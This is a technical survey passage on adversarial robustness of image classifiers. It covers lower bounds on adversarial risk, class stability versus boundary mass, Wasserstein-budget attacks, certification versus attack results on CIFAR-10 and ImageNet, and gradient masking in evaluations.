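An optimal loss of 0 on a data set doesn't prove that new images can be classified robustly. Suppose some classifier has the lowest adversarial risk on the whole population. Its average loss over random samples equals that risk, and the best classifier for each sample does at least as well on that sample. The optimal loss on a sample is therefore, on average, less than or equal to the optimal loss on the population.

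The sample optimum can be lower than the true optimum by ½, the largest possible difference. If 50,000 inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions and labeled by coin flips, the closest two are about 1.33 apart, so at a radius of 0.65 there are no conflicts and the sample optimum is 0. But no classifier can have an expected error below ½ on new inputs, even without an attack.

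Dai and colleagues' figures for the MNIST digits 1, 4 and 7 show the effect of sample size:

| Euclidean radius | All training images | 1,000 training images per digit | 1,000 test images per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0045 | 0.0020 | 0.0025 |
| 2.5 | 0.026 | 0.019 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.110 | 0.088 | 0.077 |
| 3.5 | 0.259 | 0.228 | 0.218 |

The full training set has about six times as many images as the subset, and its optimum is higher at every radius. The increase at radius 3 is about a quarter, far too small to explain the gaps above if the trend continues. But the table covers only three digits, and the trend may differ for photographs.

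Pydi and Jog tried to correct for the missing data by replacing each image with a cloud of normally distributed noise around it. For CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 3, this raised the lower bound from 0 to 0.25. The result depends heavily on the noise's standard deviation, which they set to half the average distance between images of the two classes. With that much noise, two clouds at the average distance overlap enough to cause a 16% error rate without any attack. The 0.25 is therefore a limit for classifying very noisy images, and it may be far above the limit for real ones.

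A different theory, based on concentration of measure (the phenomenon behind isoperimetry), predicts that in high dimensions even a small error rate makes most inputs vulnerable. Suppose the inputs are normally distributed with length about 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier errs on a region that contains 1% of them. Whatever the region's shape, at least half of all inputs lie within 0.042 of it, and at least 99% within 0.084. Dai and colleagues cite bounds of this kind by Dohmatob and by Mahloujifar and others, but do not consider them comparable with $R^*_\varepsilon$, because those papers define the loss differently. The bounds also assume that the classifier makes some errors, so they don't rule out a perfect one. On real images, the later calculations of $R^*_\varepsilon$ found no unavoidable errors at the radii where trained models fail. That is only weak evidence against concentration,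 because inputs on the sphere are just as concentrated and their sample optimum is also 0.

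## Which distances decide the risk under attack

Class stability and boundary mass both summarise how far a classifier's inputs lie from its decision boundary, but they can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Which one to use depends on how widely the distances vary and on whether the attacker has a fixed limit for each input or a total budget to spread across inputs.

### The average as an area

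Write $h$ for the distance from a random input to the decision boundary. Any non-negative number is the length of the interval from 0 up to it, so $h$ is the integral over $\varepsilon$ of a function that equals 1 while $\varepsilon<h$ and 0 afterwards. Taking the expectation gives

$$S(f)=\int_0^\infty\Pr[h>\varepsilon]\,d\varepsilon=\int_0^\infty\big(1-B_\varepsilon(f)\big)\,d\varepsilon.$$

Whether inputs at distance exactly $\varepsilon$ count towards $B_\varepsilon$ doesn't affect the integral, because such inputs have positive probability at at most countably many radii. Class stability therefore averages over all radii the quantity that boundary mass measures at a single radius.

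By the same argument, the average distance to error is the integral of $1-R_\varepsilon(f)$. This is the area under the curve that Scionis and colleagues plot, which shows the share of inputs still classified correctly as the attack grows. In *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* (2021), the attacker alters training data and the budget is a whole number, so a sum over all budgets replaces the integral.

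Stopping the integral at a radius $r$ gives the average of $\min(h,r)$. Experimenters estimate this capped average when they record $r$ for every input on which all attacks fail, as von Berg and colleagues did with $r=2$.

### Two classifiers with the same average

The average depends on the whole curve, but many different curves enclose the same area and so give the same average. Suppose classifier A has half of its inputs at distance 0.01 from the boundary and half at 1.99, while classifier B has every input at distance 1. Both have a class stability of 1.

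| Attack radius | Boundary mass of A | Boundary mass of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | ½ | 0 |
| 0.5 | ½ | 0 |
| 1.5 | ½ | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 1 |

B is the better choice against small perturbations, although the averages are equal. Comparing the classifiers at a single radius can mislead too, since A is better at 1.5. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of radii with no radius in common, such a reversal can occur between the lists. Some distribution on the line has two classifiers, both perfectly accurate without an attack, such that one has the lower adversarial risk at every radius in the first list and the other at every radius in the second. Whether the risk curves cross can also depend on the norm. In another of their examples, the curves of two linear classifiers cross under $\ell_2$ attacks but not under $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

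A small average distance to the boundary proves vulnerability. At most a share $S/\varepsilon$ of the inputs can be at distance $\varepsilon$ or more, because a larger share would push the average above $S$. Hence $B_\varepsilon\ge1-S/\varepsilon$. For example, if the average is 0.05, at least half of the inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary.

A large average proves much less. If no distance exceeds $h_{\max}$, then $S\le\varepsilon B_\varepsilon+h_{\max}(1-B_\varepsilon)$, which for $\varepsilon<S$ rearranges to

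$$B_\varepsilon\;\le\;\frac{h_{\max}-S}{h_{\max}-\varepsilon}.$$

For $S=1$, $h_{\max}=1.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$ the limit is 0.52, so classifier A is almost as vulnerable as its average allows.

### When distances concentrate

Defenders of the average can reply that high-dimensional data rule out a classifier like A. Under isoperimetry, as in the proof of the law for the zero-one loss in *The Price of Robustness*, few inputs lie closer than half the average:

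$$\Pr\big[h\le S/2\big]\;\le\;\exp\!\Big(-\frac{dS^2}{8c}\Big).$$

With $d=3{,}072$, $c=1$ and $S=0.1$, the bound is about 0.02, so an attack of radius just under 0.05 can change the label of at most 2% of inputs. (The factor of 2 used earlier would give 0.04, but the smaller figure is correct for normally distributed inputs.) For classifier A, every distance would have to differ from the mean by 0.99, which under isoperimetry has a probability below $10^{-650}$.

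The reply is sound, but it helps mainly with classifiers that assign one label much more often than the other. The bound is informative only when $S$ is several times $\sqrt{c/d}$, which here is 0.018. The earlier limit on how stable a classifier can be implies that $S=0.1$ requires the rarer label to have a probability below 2%. For normal inputs and equally common labels, even the most stable classifier has an average distance of 0.014. About 31% of inputs then lie within half the average, while the bound is 0.92, which is too loose to be useful.

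If real data are not isoperimetric, even this limited protection fails. Two equally large, tight clusters at distances 0.01 and 1.99 from the boundary reproduce classifier A, even if each cluster is isoperimetric by itself. A low effective dimension instead loosens the bound, which rises to 0.95 when $d=40$ and the other values are unchanged. The inequality $R_\varepsilon\le R_0+B_\varepsilon$ still holds in both cases, but a large average distance no longer implies a small $B_\varepsilon$.

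Concentration can also limit a classifier's robustness. A lemma in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) converts statements about adversarial risk into ones about the average distance to error. In the earlier example, the inputs are normal in 3,072 dimensions and the classifier errs on 1% of them. Among error regions of that probability, a halfspace is the hardest to reach at every radius, and integrating its curve shows that the average distance to error is at most 0.042.

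### Average distance and accuracy

As constant classifiers show, the average distance to the boundary may be large for an inaccurate classifier. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, make this objection precise for linear classifiers. Let the inputs have length at most $M$, let the two classes have probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ and means $m_+$ and $m_-$, and let the classifier predict the sign of $w\cdot x+b$ with $|b|\le M\|w\|$, which excludes classifiers that trivially give every input the same label. Then

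$$S(f)\;\le\;\|p_+m_+-p_-m_-\|+M\big(|p_+-p_-|+4R_0(f)\big).$$

For equally common classes and $b=0$, they sharpen this to

$$S(f)\;\le\;\tfrac12\|m_+-m_-\|+2M\,R_0(f).$$

To prove the sharper version, we scale $w$ to length 1, so that the distance from $x$ to the boundary is $|w\cdot x|$. This distance equals $y\,w\cdot x$ for a correctly classified input and $y\,w\cdot x+2|w\cdot x|$ for a misclassified one. The average of $y\,w\cdot x$ is $\tfrac12w\cdot(m_+-m_-)$, which is at most half the distance between the means. The extra term is at most $2M$ and occurs with probability $R_0$, so it adds at most $2MR_0$ to the average distance.

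Fawzi and colleagues call the distance between the class means the distinguishability of the classes. If it is 0.1 and $M=1$, the average distance to the boundary is at most 0.05 for a linear classifier with no errors and at most 0.25 for one with a 10% error rate. The bound rises partly because misclassified inputs count as safe when they are far from the boundary. The distance to error is zero for every misclassified input, so using it instead replaces $2M$ by $M$ and lowers the second bound to 0.15.

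Their example uses square images with $d$ pixels, each showing one vertical or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount $a$ in vertical-line images and darker by $a$ in horizontal-line images. A linear classifier can get every label right by adding up the pixels, but the average distance from an image to its decision boundary is only $a\sqrt d$. The theorem shows that no error-free linear classifier does better. For $2\times2$ images with $a=0.05$, that distance is 0.1, compared with 0.71 for a quadratic classifier that detects the line's direction and also gets every label right.

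Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, cite this work as showing that a lower error rate leads to a lower average distance, and give it as the reason why few people maximise the average. That overstates the result. The theorem gives an upper limit that rises with the error rate, and a classifier may be far below the limit. In fact, accuracy and distance improved together when Fawzi and colleagues trained five support vector machines to tell the digit 4 from the digit 5:

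| Classifier | Test error | Average distance found |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 |
| Radial, wide kernel | 1.1% | 0.16 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 |
| Radial, narrow kernel | 0.5% | 0.32 |

The average distance from an image to the nearest image of the other digit was 0.72, so all five boundaries were much closer to the images than necessary. The comparison mixes different families of classifiers, which fits the researchers' view that inflexible classifiers are the problem, but it does not test the trade-off within the linear family.

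*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) avoids both the average and the restriction to particular families. It assumes that a generator with Lipschitz constant $L$ produces the data from normally distributed noise. For any classifier that assigns no label to more than half of the inputs, over 80% of the inputs then lie within $2L$ of the decision boundary. This limit is strong when $L$ is far below $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is now the dimension of the noise.

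### An attacker with a shared budget

So far the attacker could move every input by up to $\varepsilon$. A 1-Wasserstein budget $\delta$ instead limits only the average movement. Ho-Nguyen and Wright compute the worst-case error from a duality formula that Blanchet and Murthy had proved:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_1(P,Q)\le\delta}\Pr_Q[\text{error}]\;=\;\inf_{t>0}\Big\{\delta t+\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1-t\,d_{\mathrm{err}})\big]\Big\}.$$

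Here $P$ is the data distribution and $Q$ is any distribution the attacker can reach without changing true labels. The number $t$ is the penalty per unit of distance. The attacker gains 1 for causing an error but incurs a penalty of $t\,d_{\mathrm{err}}$, so an attack yields a net gain only on inputs with $d_{\mathrm{err}} < 1/t$.

For a finite data set this is a knapsack problem, and the attacker does best by using the budget on the inputs nearest to error first. Suppose four inputs are equally likely, with distances to error of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, and the budget is 0.03. The first is already misclassified. Moving all of the second would require $0.25\times0.2=0.05$, which exceeds the budget, but the attacker can move $0.03/0.2=0.15$ of the probability mass by attacking the second input 60% of the time it occurs. The worst-case error therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.40.

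The dual formula confirms the answer. At $t=5$ the expectation is 0.25, because only the first input contributes, and $\delta t=0.15$. The rise has slope $1/0.2=5$, although the first-order formula for smooth losses would predict zero. With a larger budget, the attacker moves on to more distant inputs and the slope falls:

| Budget | Worst-case error | Slope | Distance of the input being moved |
|---|---|---|---|
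| 0 to 0.05 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 to 0.175 | 0.50 to 0.75 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.175 to 0.425 | 0.75 to 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

The last budget in the table, 0.425, is the average of the four distances. In general, the average distance to error is the smallest budget that lets the attacker cause an error on every input, so it is the right summary for an attacker strong enough to do that.

### From the nearest input to the average

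Weaker attackers reach only some of the inputs. The relevant quantity for them is the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst share $\rho$ of outcomes. Here it is the average of the smallest distances to error:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho=\sup_{t>0}\Big\{t+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb E\big[\min(0,\,d_{\mathrm{err}}-t)\big]\Big\}.$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst-case error is at most $\rho$ exactly when $\rho\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho\ge\delta$. In the four-input example, the nearest 40% of the mass has 25% at distance 0 and 15% at distance 0.2. The average distance over this 40% is 0.075, and $0.4\times0.075$ equals the budget of 0.03. They also show that a classifier minimises the worst-case error if and only if it maximises $\mathrm{CVaR}_\rho$, where $\rho$ is the lowest achievable worst-case error.

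At $\rho=1$ this is the average distance to error. At the other extreme, when the budget $\delta$ is very small, the correctly classified input nearest to error is decisive. For a small enough $\delta$, the best classifier has the fewest possible errors and, among classifiers with that many, the largest margin, meaning the distance to error from its nearest correctly classified input. Minimising ordinary adversarial risk doesn't single out this classifier, because at a small radius $\varepsilon$ every classifier with the fewest errors and a margin above $\varepsilon$ has the same risk. With $n$ equally weighted examples, the guarantee holds only when $\delta$ is less than the largest margin divided by $n$, which is 0.00001 for 50,000 examples and a margin of 0.5.

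Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* how much sharing the budget can matter for a trained network. They attacked one CIFAR-10 model with 84.6% accuracy on unaltered images, using an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and Wasserstein distances of different orders $p$. Order $p=\infty$ is the ordinary attack.

| Order $p$ | Lowest accuracy found |
|---|---|
| ∞ | 55.5% |
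| 2 | 25.2% |
| 1 | 12.9% |

The result for $p=1$ implies that the nearest 87% of images, including those already misclassified, have an average distance to error of at most $8/0.87\approx9.2$ steps of 1/255. Many images that survive the ordinary attack must therefore be only slightly out of its reach. The two attackers differ in strength even with the same nominal budget. A limit per input suits an attacker who must keep every change hard to notice, while a shared budget suits one who can make a few large changes as long as the average stays small.

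### Linear classifiers and the ramp loss

For a linear classifier, the distance to error is $\max(0,\,y(w\cdot x+b))/\|w\|_*$. Ho-Nguyen and Wright substitute this into the duality formula and absorb the price $t$ into the length of $w$. Finding the linear classifier with the lowest worst-case error then becomes

$$\min_{w,b}\;\Big\{\delta\|w\|_*+\mathbb E\big[L_R\big(y(w\cdot x+b)\big)\big]\Big\},\qquad L_R(r)=\min\big(1,\max(0,1-r)\big).$$

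$L_R$ is the ramp loss, the earlier $\rho$-margin loss with $\rho=1$. Here it gives an exact reformulation, not just an upper bound, because the minimisation also chooses the scale of $w$. At the best scale, $1/\|w\|_*$ is the distance beyond which the attacker does not perturb inputs.

Other losses may rank classifiers incorrectly under this kind of attack. Le and colleagues prove that a loss gives the same ranking as the zero-one loss on every data set and at every budget only if it is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy does not meet this condition. For example, suppose 100 inputs are so far apart that the attacker's budget makes almost no difference. A two-class model that is barely right on all of them has a cross-entropy of about 0.693, while a model that is barely wrong on 99 and confidently right on the last has about 0.686. Cross-entropy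 therefore ranks the second model higher, despite its 99% error rate. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that the two losses ranked in opposite orders.

The ramp loss is not convex, so an optimiser might get stuck in a poor local minimum. Ho-Nguyen and Wright tested a smoothed version on separable synthetic data, starting the optimiser from 20 random points on each of 10 data sets. With 5 input dimensions, 800 to 1,600 examples were enough for every run to reach the same solution, and with 40 dimensions it took 6,400 to 12,800. For spherically symmetric, linearly separable data, they prove that the global minimum is the only stationary point.

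In another experiment, about 5%, 10% or 15% of the training examples were mislabelled and moved further from the true boundary. The test error of the model trained with the hinge loss rose sharply, while the ramp-loss model's error changed much less. On clean test data, the ramp-loss model's conditional value-at-risk was at least as high as the hinge-loss model's for every $\rho$. The hinge loss grows without limit as an example moves further onto the wrong side, whereas the ramp loss stops at 1. The experiment therefore mostly shows resistance to bad training labels, and the larger distances may result from that.

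### A square root near the boundary

In the four-input example, a gap separated the correctly classified inputs from the nearest error, so the worst-case error rose in proportion to the budget. Continuous data usually leave no such gap. Suppose the distances to error of correctly classified inputs have a density that is close to $g>0$ near zero. An attacker who moves every such input within a distance $s$ causes errors on a mass of $gs$. The cost is

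$$\int_0^s u\,g\,du=\tfrac12gs^2.$$

Setting this equal to $\delta$ gives $s=\sqrt{2\delta/g}$, so the worst-case error rises by

$$gs=\sqrt{2g\delta}.$$

Quadrupling the budget doubles the rise in risk, and the slope at $\delta=0$ is infinite. If both classes have continuous densities, $g$ is the density-weighted perimeter of the decision regions, which also determines how fast ordinary adversarial risk rises at small radii.

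The same calculation for order $p$ uses the cost $u^p$ and the budget $\delta^p$, and the rise is then proportional to $\delta^{p/(p+1)}$. Take the earlier example of inputs uniform between −1 and 1, all with true label "positive", and a classifier that predicts the sign. Then $g=\tfrac12$, and a budget of 0.01 has these effects:

| Order $p$ | Rise proportional to | Furthest input moved | Rise in error |
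|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\delta^{1/2}$ | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | $\delta^{2/3}$ | 0.084 | 0.042 |
| ∞ | $\delta$ | 0.01 | 0.005 |

Because of the square root, a budget that allows for sampling error can be far smaller than $1/\sqrt n$. A budget of $1/\sqrt n$ would suit a smooth loss, which rises by about the same order. With 10,000 examples, that budget is 0.01 and raises the worst-case error in this example by 0.1, while the standard error of a measured error rate is at most 0.005.

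### Data that would decide between the summaries

A list of every test input's distance to error would be enough to compute all of these risks. The share of distances below $\varepsilon$ gives the adversarial risk, the mean gives the budget for complete failure, and running totals of the sorted distances give the worst-case error for any shared budget. Scionis and colleagues argue for reporting the whole curve. Since attacks can only overestimate distances, the list should also include certified radii as lower bounds. The smallest distances need the most care because they determine the risk at small radii and budgets.

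With such lists for many networks, one could rank the networks by average distance, by risk at several radii and by conditional value-at-risk. If the rankings agreed, the choice of summary would hardly matter. They may not agree, since the two CIFAR-10 networks changed order between radii of 1/255 and 4/255.

Measuring distances to the boundary would also test the isoperimetry defence. Integrating the isoperimetric bound shows that the standard deviation of these distances can be at most $2\sqrt{c/d}$, or 0.036 for $d=3{,}072$ and $c=1$. A larger spread on images scaled to length about 1 would rule out those values, and separate figures for each class could reveal whether a high average hides a few vulnerable groups. But distances alone cannot show whether attackers face a limit on the change to each input or on the average change. That requires evidence about the attackers, such as how much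 they alter different inputs when they can choose.

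## Measuring these quantities on trained networks

A trained network may have millions of parameters, and nobody knows a practical way to compute the exact distance from an input to the network's decision boundary. Researchers therefore disagree about whether a replacement for smoothness has to be computable. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) argues that a safety-critical system is only as reliable as the measurement of its robustness, and that testing it against known attacks does not guarantee robustness to other perturbations. Class stability suggests that a replacement need not be computable, because the law relating class stability to model size holds whether or not anyone can compute it.

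Requiring these quantities to be computable seems right for deployment but too strict for theory. Someone deciding whether to trust a prediction needs the quantity's value at that input, but a theorem can be stated for any well-defined quantity, and upper and lower bounds on it may be enough to test the theorem.

### Why exact values are out of reach

Complete verification means deciding whether any perturbation within a given radius changes the label. Brau, Piras and colleagues cite a proof by Katz and others that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. If we fix the state of every unit, the network is linear and the check is easy. But 50 units have about $10^{15}$ combinations of states. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, so verification is feasible for small networks.

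Computing the exact distance is at least as hard as verification, because the distance determines the answer to the verification question at every radius. Conversely, the distance can be found by bisection with a complete verifier. If the distance is below 1, ten calls to the verifier are enough to find it to within 0.001.

Class stability and boundary mass are averages over inputs, so measuring them also requires sampling. The sampling is easy, since 10,000 test images keep the standard error of a measured boundary mass to at most half a percentage point. But each image still poses a verification problem.

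The Lipschitz constant of the scores is also NP-hard to compute, and for some networks it is infinite. An attention layer, the main component of a transformer, weights its inputs by products of those same inputs, so its slope grows without limit as the inputs grow. If the inputs stay within a fixed range, the constant is finite but may be very large. Brau, Piras and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The label-based quantities, such as the distance to the boundary, are still well defined for a transformer whose Lipschitz constant is infinite.

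Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, approximate an input's distance to the decision boundary by following the gradient from the input in a straight line until the predicted label changes. The length of this line is never less than the true distance. They prove that it is not much greater if the input is closer to the boundary than a threshold that depends on the first and second derivatives of the scores. They estimate this threshold from experiments, so the error bound is only as reliable as the estimate.

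### Bracketing the truth

Attacks give an upper bound on the distance to the nearest error and a lower bound on adversarial risk, and certificates give the opposite bounds. Neither a failed attack nor a missing certificate shows whether an adversarial example exists. Brau, Piras and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are independent. A linear classifier has exact certificates, but the certified radii may be tiny, while a network trained on attacked images may be hard to fool and still have no useful certificate.

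RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists both bounds for one small network. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, its provable accuracy is 32.24% and its accuracy against the leaderboard's attacks is 32.64%, so only about 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided.

The same leaderboard shows how adversarial risk divides into ordinary risk and boundary error:

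| CIFAR-10 network | Ordinary risk | Boundary error at 8/255 | Adversarial risk at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.2% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Highest accuracy under attack | 6.3% | at least 20.0% | at least 26.3% |
| Small network with certificates | 55.3% | 12.1–12.5% | 67.4–67.8% |

The two networks with similar ordinary risk have very different boundary errors. The small network has the lowest boundary error of the three, but only because it classifies so few images correctly.

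Bracketing the average distance is harder, because an attack must find the *nearest* error, not just any error within the radius. Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, run two attacks on each image and keep the smaller perturbation. One attack takes small steps and stops as soon as the label changes. The researchers found that many attacks in a popular software toolbox are unsuitable, some because they continue until they have used the whole budget. If the true distance is 0.1 and the budget is 0.5, such an attack may return 0.5. This doesn't affect the adversarial risk at 0.5, but the estimate of the average distance may be five times too high.

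Siedel and colleagues use CLEVER, the score based on sampled gradients, for the lower end of the bracket, but it performed worse than they expected. The score is an estimate without a guarantee, and Goodfellow's rounding example showed that it can be far too high. A score greater than the length of a successful attack is certainly wrong.

### Current figures

The standard test is AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. On CIFAR-10 with $\ell_\infty$ radius 8/255, the leading RobustBench network has 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack. The network dates from 2024 and still ranked first in June 2026, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a separate attack, BETA, matches AutoAttack's results on CIFAR-10. This suggests that AutoAttack misses few errors on such networks, although both attacks could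 miss the same ones.

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports top AutoAttack accuracies of 87.28% on CIFAR-10 for Euclidean attacks of radius 0.5 and 62.12% on ImageNet for $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 4/255. These are the highest on that leaderboard, but higher results may exist elsewhere. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, using a network with a billion parameters trained on a billion images.

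Certified accuracy is lower. The 1-Lipschitz networks of Hu and colleagues lead among methods with deterministic certificates. For randomised smoothing, a useful reference point is Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, which removes the added noise with a diffusion model before classifying the image. The table compares these certificates with the results under attack:

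| Data set | Norm and radius | Method | Accuracy | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | AutoAttack | 87.3% | July 2026 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Certified by smoothing | 65.5% | 2022 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 0.42 | Certified, 1-Lipschitz | 55.8% | January 2026 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 62.1% | July 2026 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 0.5 | Certified by smoothing | 71% | 2022 |
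| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 0.14 | Certified, 1-Lipschitz | 41.2% | January 2026 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 1 | Certified, 1-Lipschitz | 22.4% | January 2026 |

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) reports a 15.6% relative gain at radius 0.5 on CIFAR-10 over earlier methods that adapt the noise to the input.

On CIFAR-10 at Euclidean radius 0.5, the gap between the attack result and the smoothing certificate is about 22 percentage points. For the 1-Lipschitz network it is at least 31 points, since certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows from 0.42 to 0.5. The ImageNet rows do not give a comparable gap, because a Euclidean radius of 1 guarantees safety only against changes of about 0.66/255 per pixel value in a 224×224 colour image, while the $\ell_\infty$ attack may change every value by 4/255.

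These gaps compare different networks, so they do not measure our uncertainty about any single one. The small network with certificates has a gap of only 0.4 points, yet its accuracy is less than half that of the leading network. Much of the difference may therefore reflect the accuracy that designers give up to make a network certifiable. Training against attacks also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compares 184 robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and finds that the robust networks are less accurate on these images by 3.5 to 17.5 points on average, depending on the data set and attack.

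### When zero gradients look like robustness

Networks that round their inputs, or whose hidden units output only 0 or 1, have zero gradients almost everywhere. A gradient-based attack therefore stays at its starting point and fails. But a small change to the input may still push several units past their thresholds at once and flip the label.

k-Winners-Take-All is an activation that keeps the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so the output jumps whenever the set of largest values changes. In RobustBench's example, AutoAttack left a network with this activation at 18.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but repeated runs of a gradient-free random search, together with one gradient attack, reduced it to 7.40%. Another network with the same activation had 0.16% accuracy under attacks designed for it.

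The effect also occurs near the top of the leaderboard. MeanSparse is an operator that suppresses small variations of a network's internal features around their means. The result is flat regions where gradients vanish. Evaluators adapted the attack by using the slope of a smooth approximation in place of the operator's own slope:

| Network before adding MeanSparse | Accuracy under attack without it | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adapted attack |
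|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all three cases an apparent gain of one to two points became a loss. The records Bunzel reports for Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet were also set by MeanSparse networks and measured with AutoAttack, so they are probably a little too high, though they remain valid upper bounds on accuracy under attack.

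A label-only test avoids the problem because it uses no gradients. It starts from any input with a different label and bisects the line between that input and the original image to find the boundary. It then queries the labels of random points nearby to estimate which way the boundary faces, moves along the boundary towards the original image, and repeats. The direction estimate works for the same reason that randomised smoothing can compute a slope from labels. The distance from the original image to any differently labelled point found this way is an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, even for a network made entirely of step functions.

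Attacks without access to a model's internals need many queries in high dimensions, so it is only weak evidence of robustness when they fail. If one succeeds where a gradient attack fails, that is strong evidence that the gradients are misleading. *Auto-ART* (2026) builds this check into a testing tool, which looks for discrepancies between the results of attacks with and without that access.

### Networks trained on the zero-one loss

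A few researchers have trained networks on the zero-one loss. Xue, Xie and Roshan did so in *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020), using a network with 20 hidden units that output only signs. Minimising the zero-one loss is NP-hard even for a single unit, and there is no gradient to follow, so their algorithm changes randomly chosen weights one at a time and keeps the change that reduces errors most. A single run reached 34% accuracy on ten-class CIFAR-10, compared with 50% for an ordinary network of the same size. A majority vote of 32 runs reached 46%, about the same as a vote of ordinary networks.

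They then attacked single networks trained to separate two classes. The table gives the sign network's accuracy on perturbed images made for various models, with $\ell_\infty$ radii of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.0625 on CIFAR-10:

| Model that the attack targeted | MNIST, digits 0 and 1 | CIFAR-10, classes 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100% | 84.2% |
| The sign network itself | 69.5% | 66.9% |
| An ordinary two-layer network | 42.3% | 63.7% |
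| A linear support vector machine | 43.5% | 70.1% |

On both data sets, images made to fool a different network lowered the sign network's accuracy more than the attack that used its own weights, so that attack missed some errors. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be the most powerful one. The sign network may therefore be less robust than its comparison with the ordinary network suggests, where the ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.4% under a direct attack.

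Their linear models give a cleaner comparison because they are the only ones for which the test was exact. The worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation for a linear classifier shifts every pixel against the sign of its weight, so no stronger attack exists. On CIFAR-10, this perturbation reduced accuracy to 0.8% for the linear model trained on the zero-one loss and to 0% for the support vector machine, so training on the zero-one loss gave no useful protection in this test.

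When a network's outputs jump, an attack can fail even though the network isn't robust, as happened with the k-Winners-Take-All network. The class-stability measurements for networks with 0-or-1 units in *The Price of Robustness* also depended on attacks finding the nearest error. Neither result shows that discrete units make a network robust.

### Which measures predict performance?

A measure that isn't a proven bound can still be a useful predictor. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared how well over 40 measures ranked them by generalisation gap, the difference between training and test accuracy. Their main statistic was Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the measure and the gap rank the same way, minus the share they rank in opposite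 ways.

Measures of sharpness, which describe how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly, did best overall. The product of the layers' spectral norms, which is the layerwise bound on the Lipschitz constant, is the easiest smoothness measure to compute. But it was a poor guide to generalisation, with which it had a strongly negative correlation.

That study concerned ordinary test error, and *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) examined the same question for accuracy under attack, using over 1,300 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and more than 100 from RobustBench. The length of the loss gradient with respect to the input tracked the robust generalisation gap most consistently, while sharpness predicted it poorly. The best predictor of ordinary generalisation therefore need not predict robust generalisation. Both studies concern the gap between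 training and test performance, which can be small because a network does badly on both the training and test data.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Two networks on RobustBench have accuracies of 91.51% and 91.58% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Under attack, one network's accuracy falls to 34% and the other's to 66%.

The ten networks in the main CIFAR-10 comparison by Hu and colleagues show how the relationship can depend on the radius. Computing Kendall's correlation between ordinary and certified accuracy from their results gives:

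| Euclidean radius | Correlation with ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.69 |
| 72/255 | 0.38 |
| 108/255 | 0.02 |

At the smallest radius, networks with higher ordinary accuracy usually have higher certified accuracy too, but at the largest radius the two are almost unrelated. The sample has only ten networks, and two of them, AOL and the similar SLL, cause most of the decline in correlation. AOL has the lowest ordinary accuracy of the ten (71.6%) but the highest certified accuracy at radius 108/255 (49.0%). Without these two networks, the correlation at the largest radius would be 0.64.

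### A test that would separate the proposals

None of these studies directly compares the main replacements for smoothness. A decisive test would use several hundred networks small enough for complete verification, so that attack strength and loose certificates could not affect the result. Researchers would compute the worst-case surrogate loss, the average certified radius, the class stability and the boundary mass on the training data, then check which quantity best ranks the networks by how much an attack raises their risk on new data. The test should use several radii, including some not used to compute the boundary mass, and compare networks with similar ordinary accuracy.

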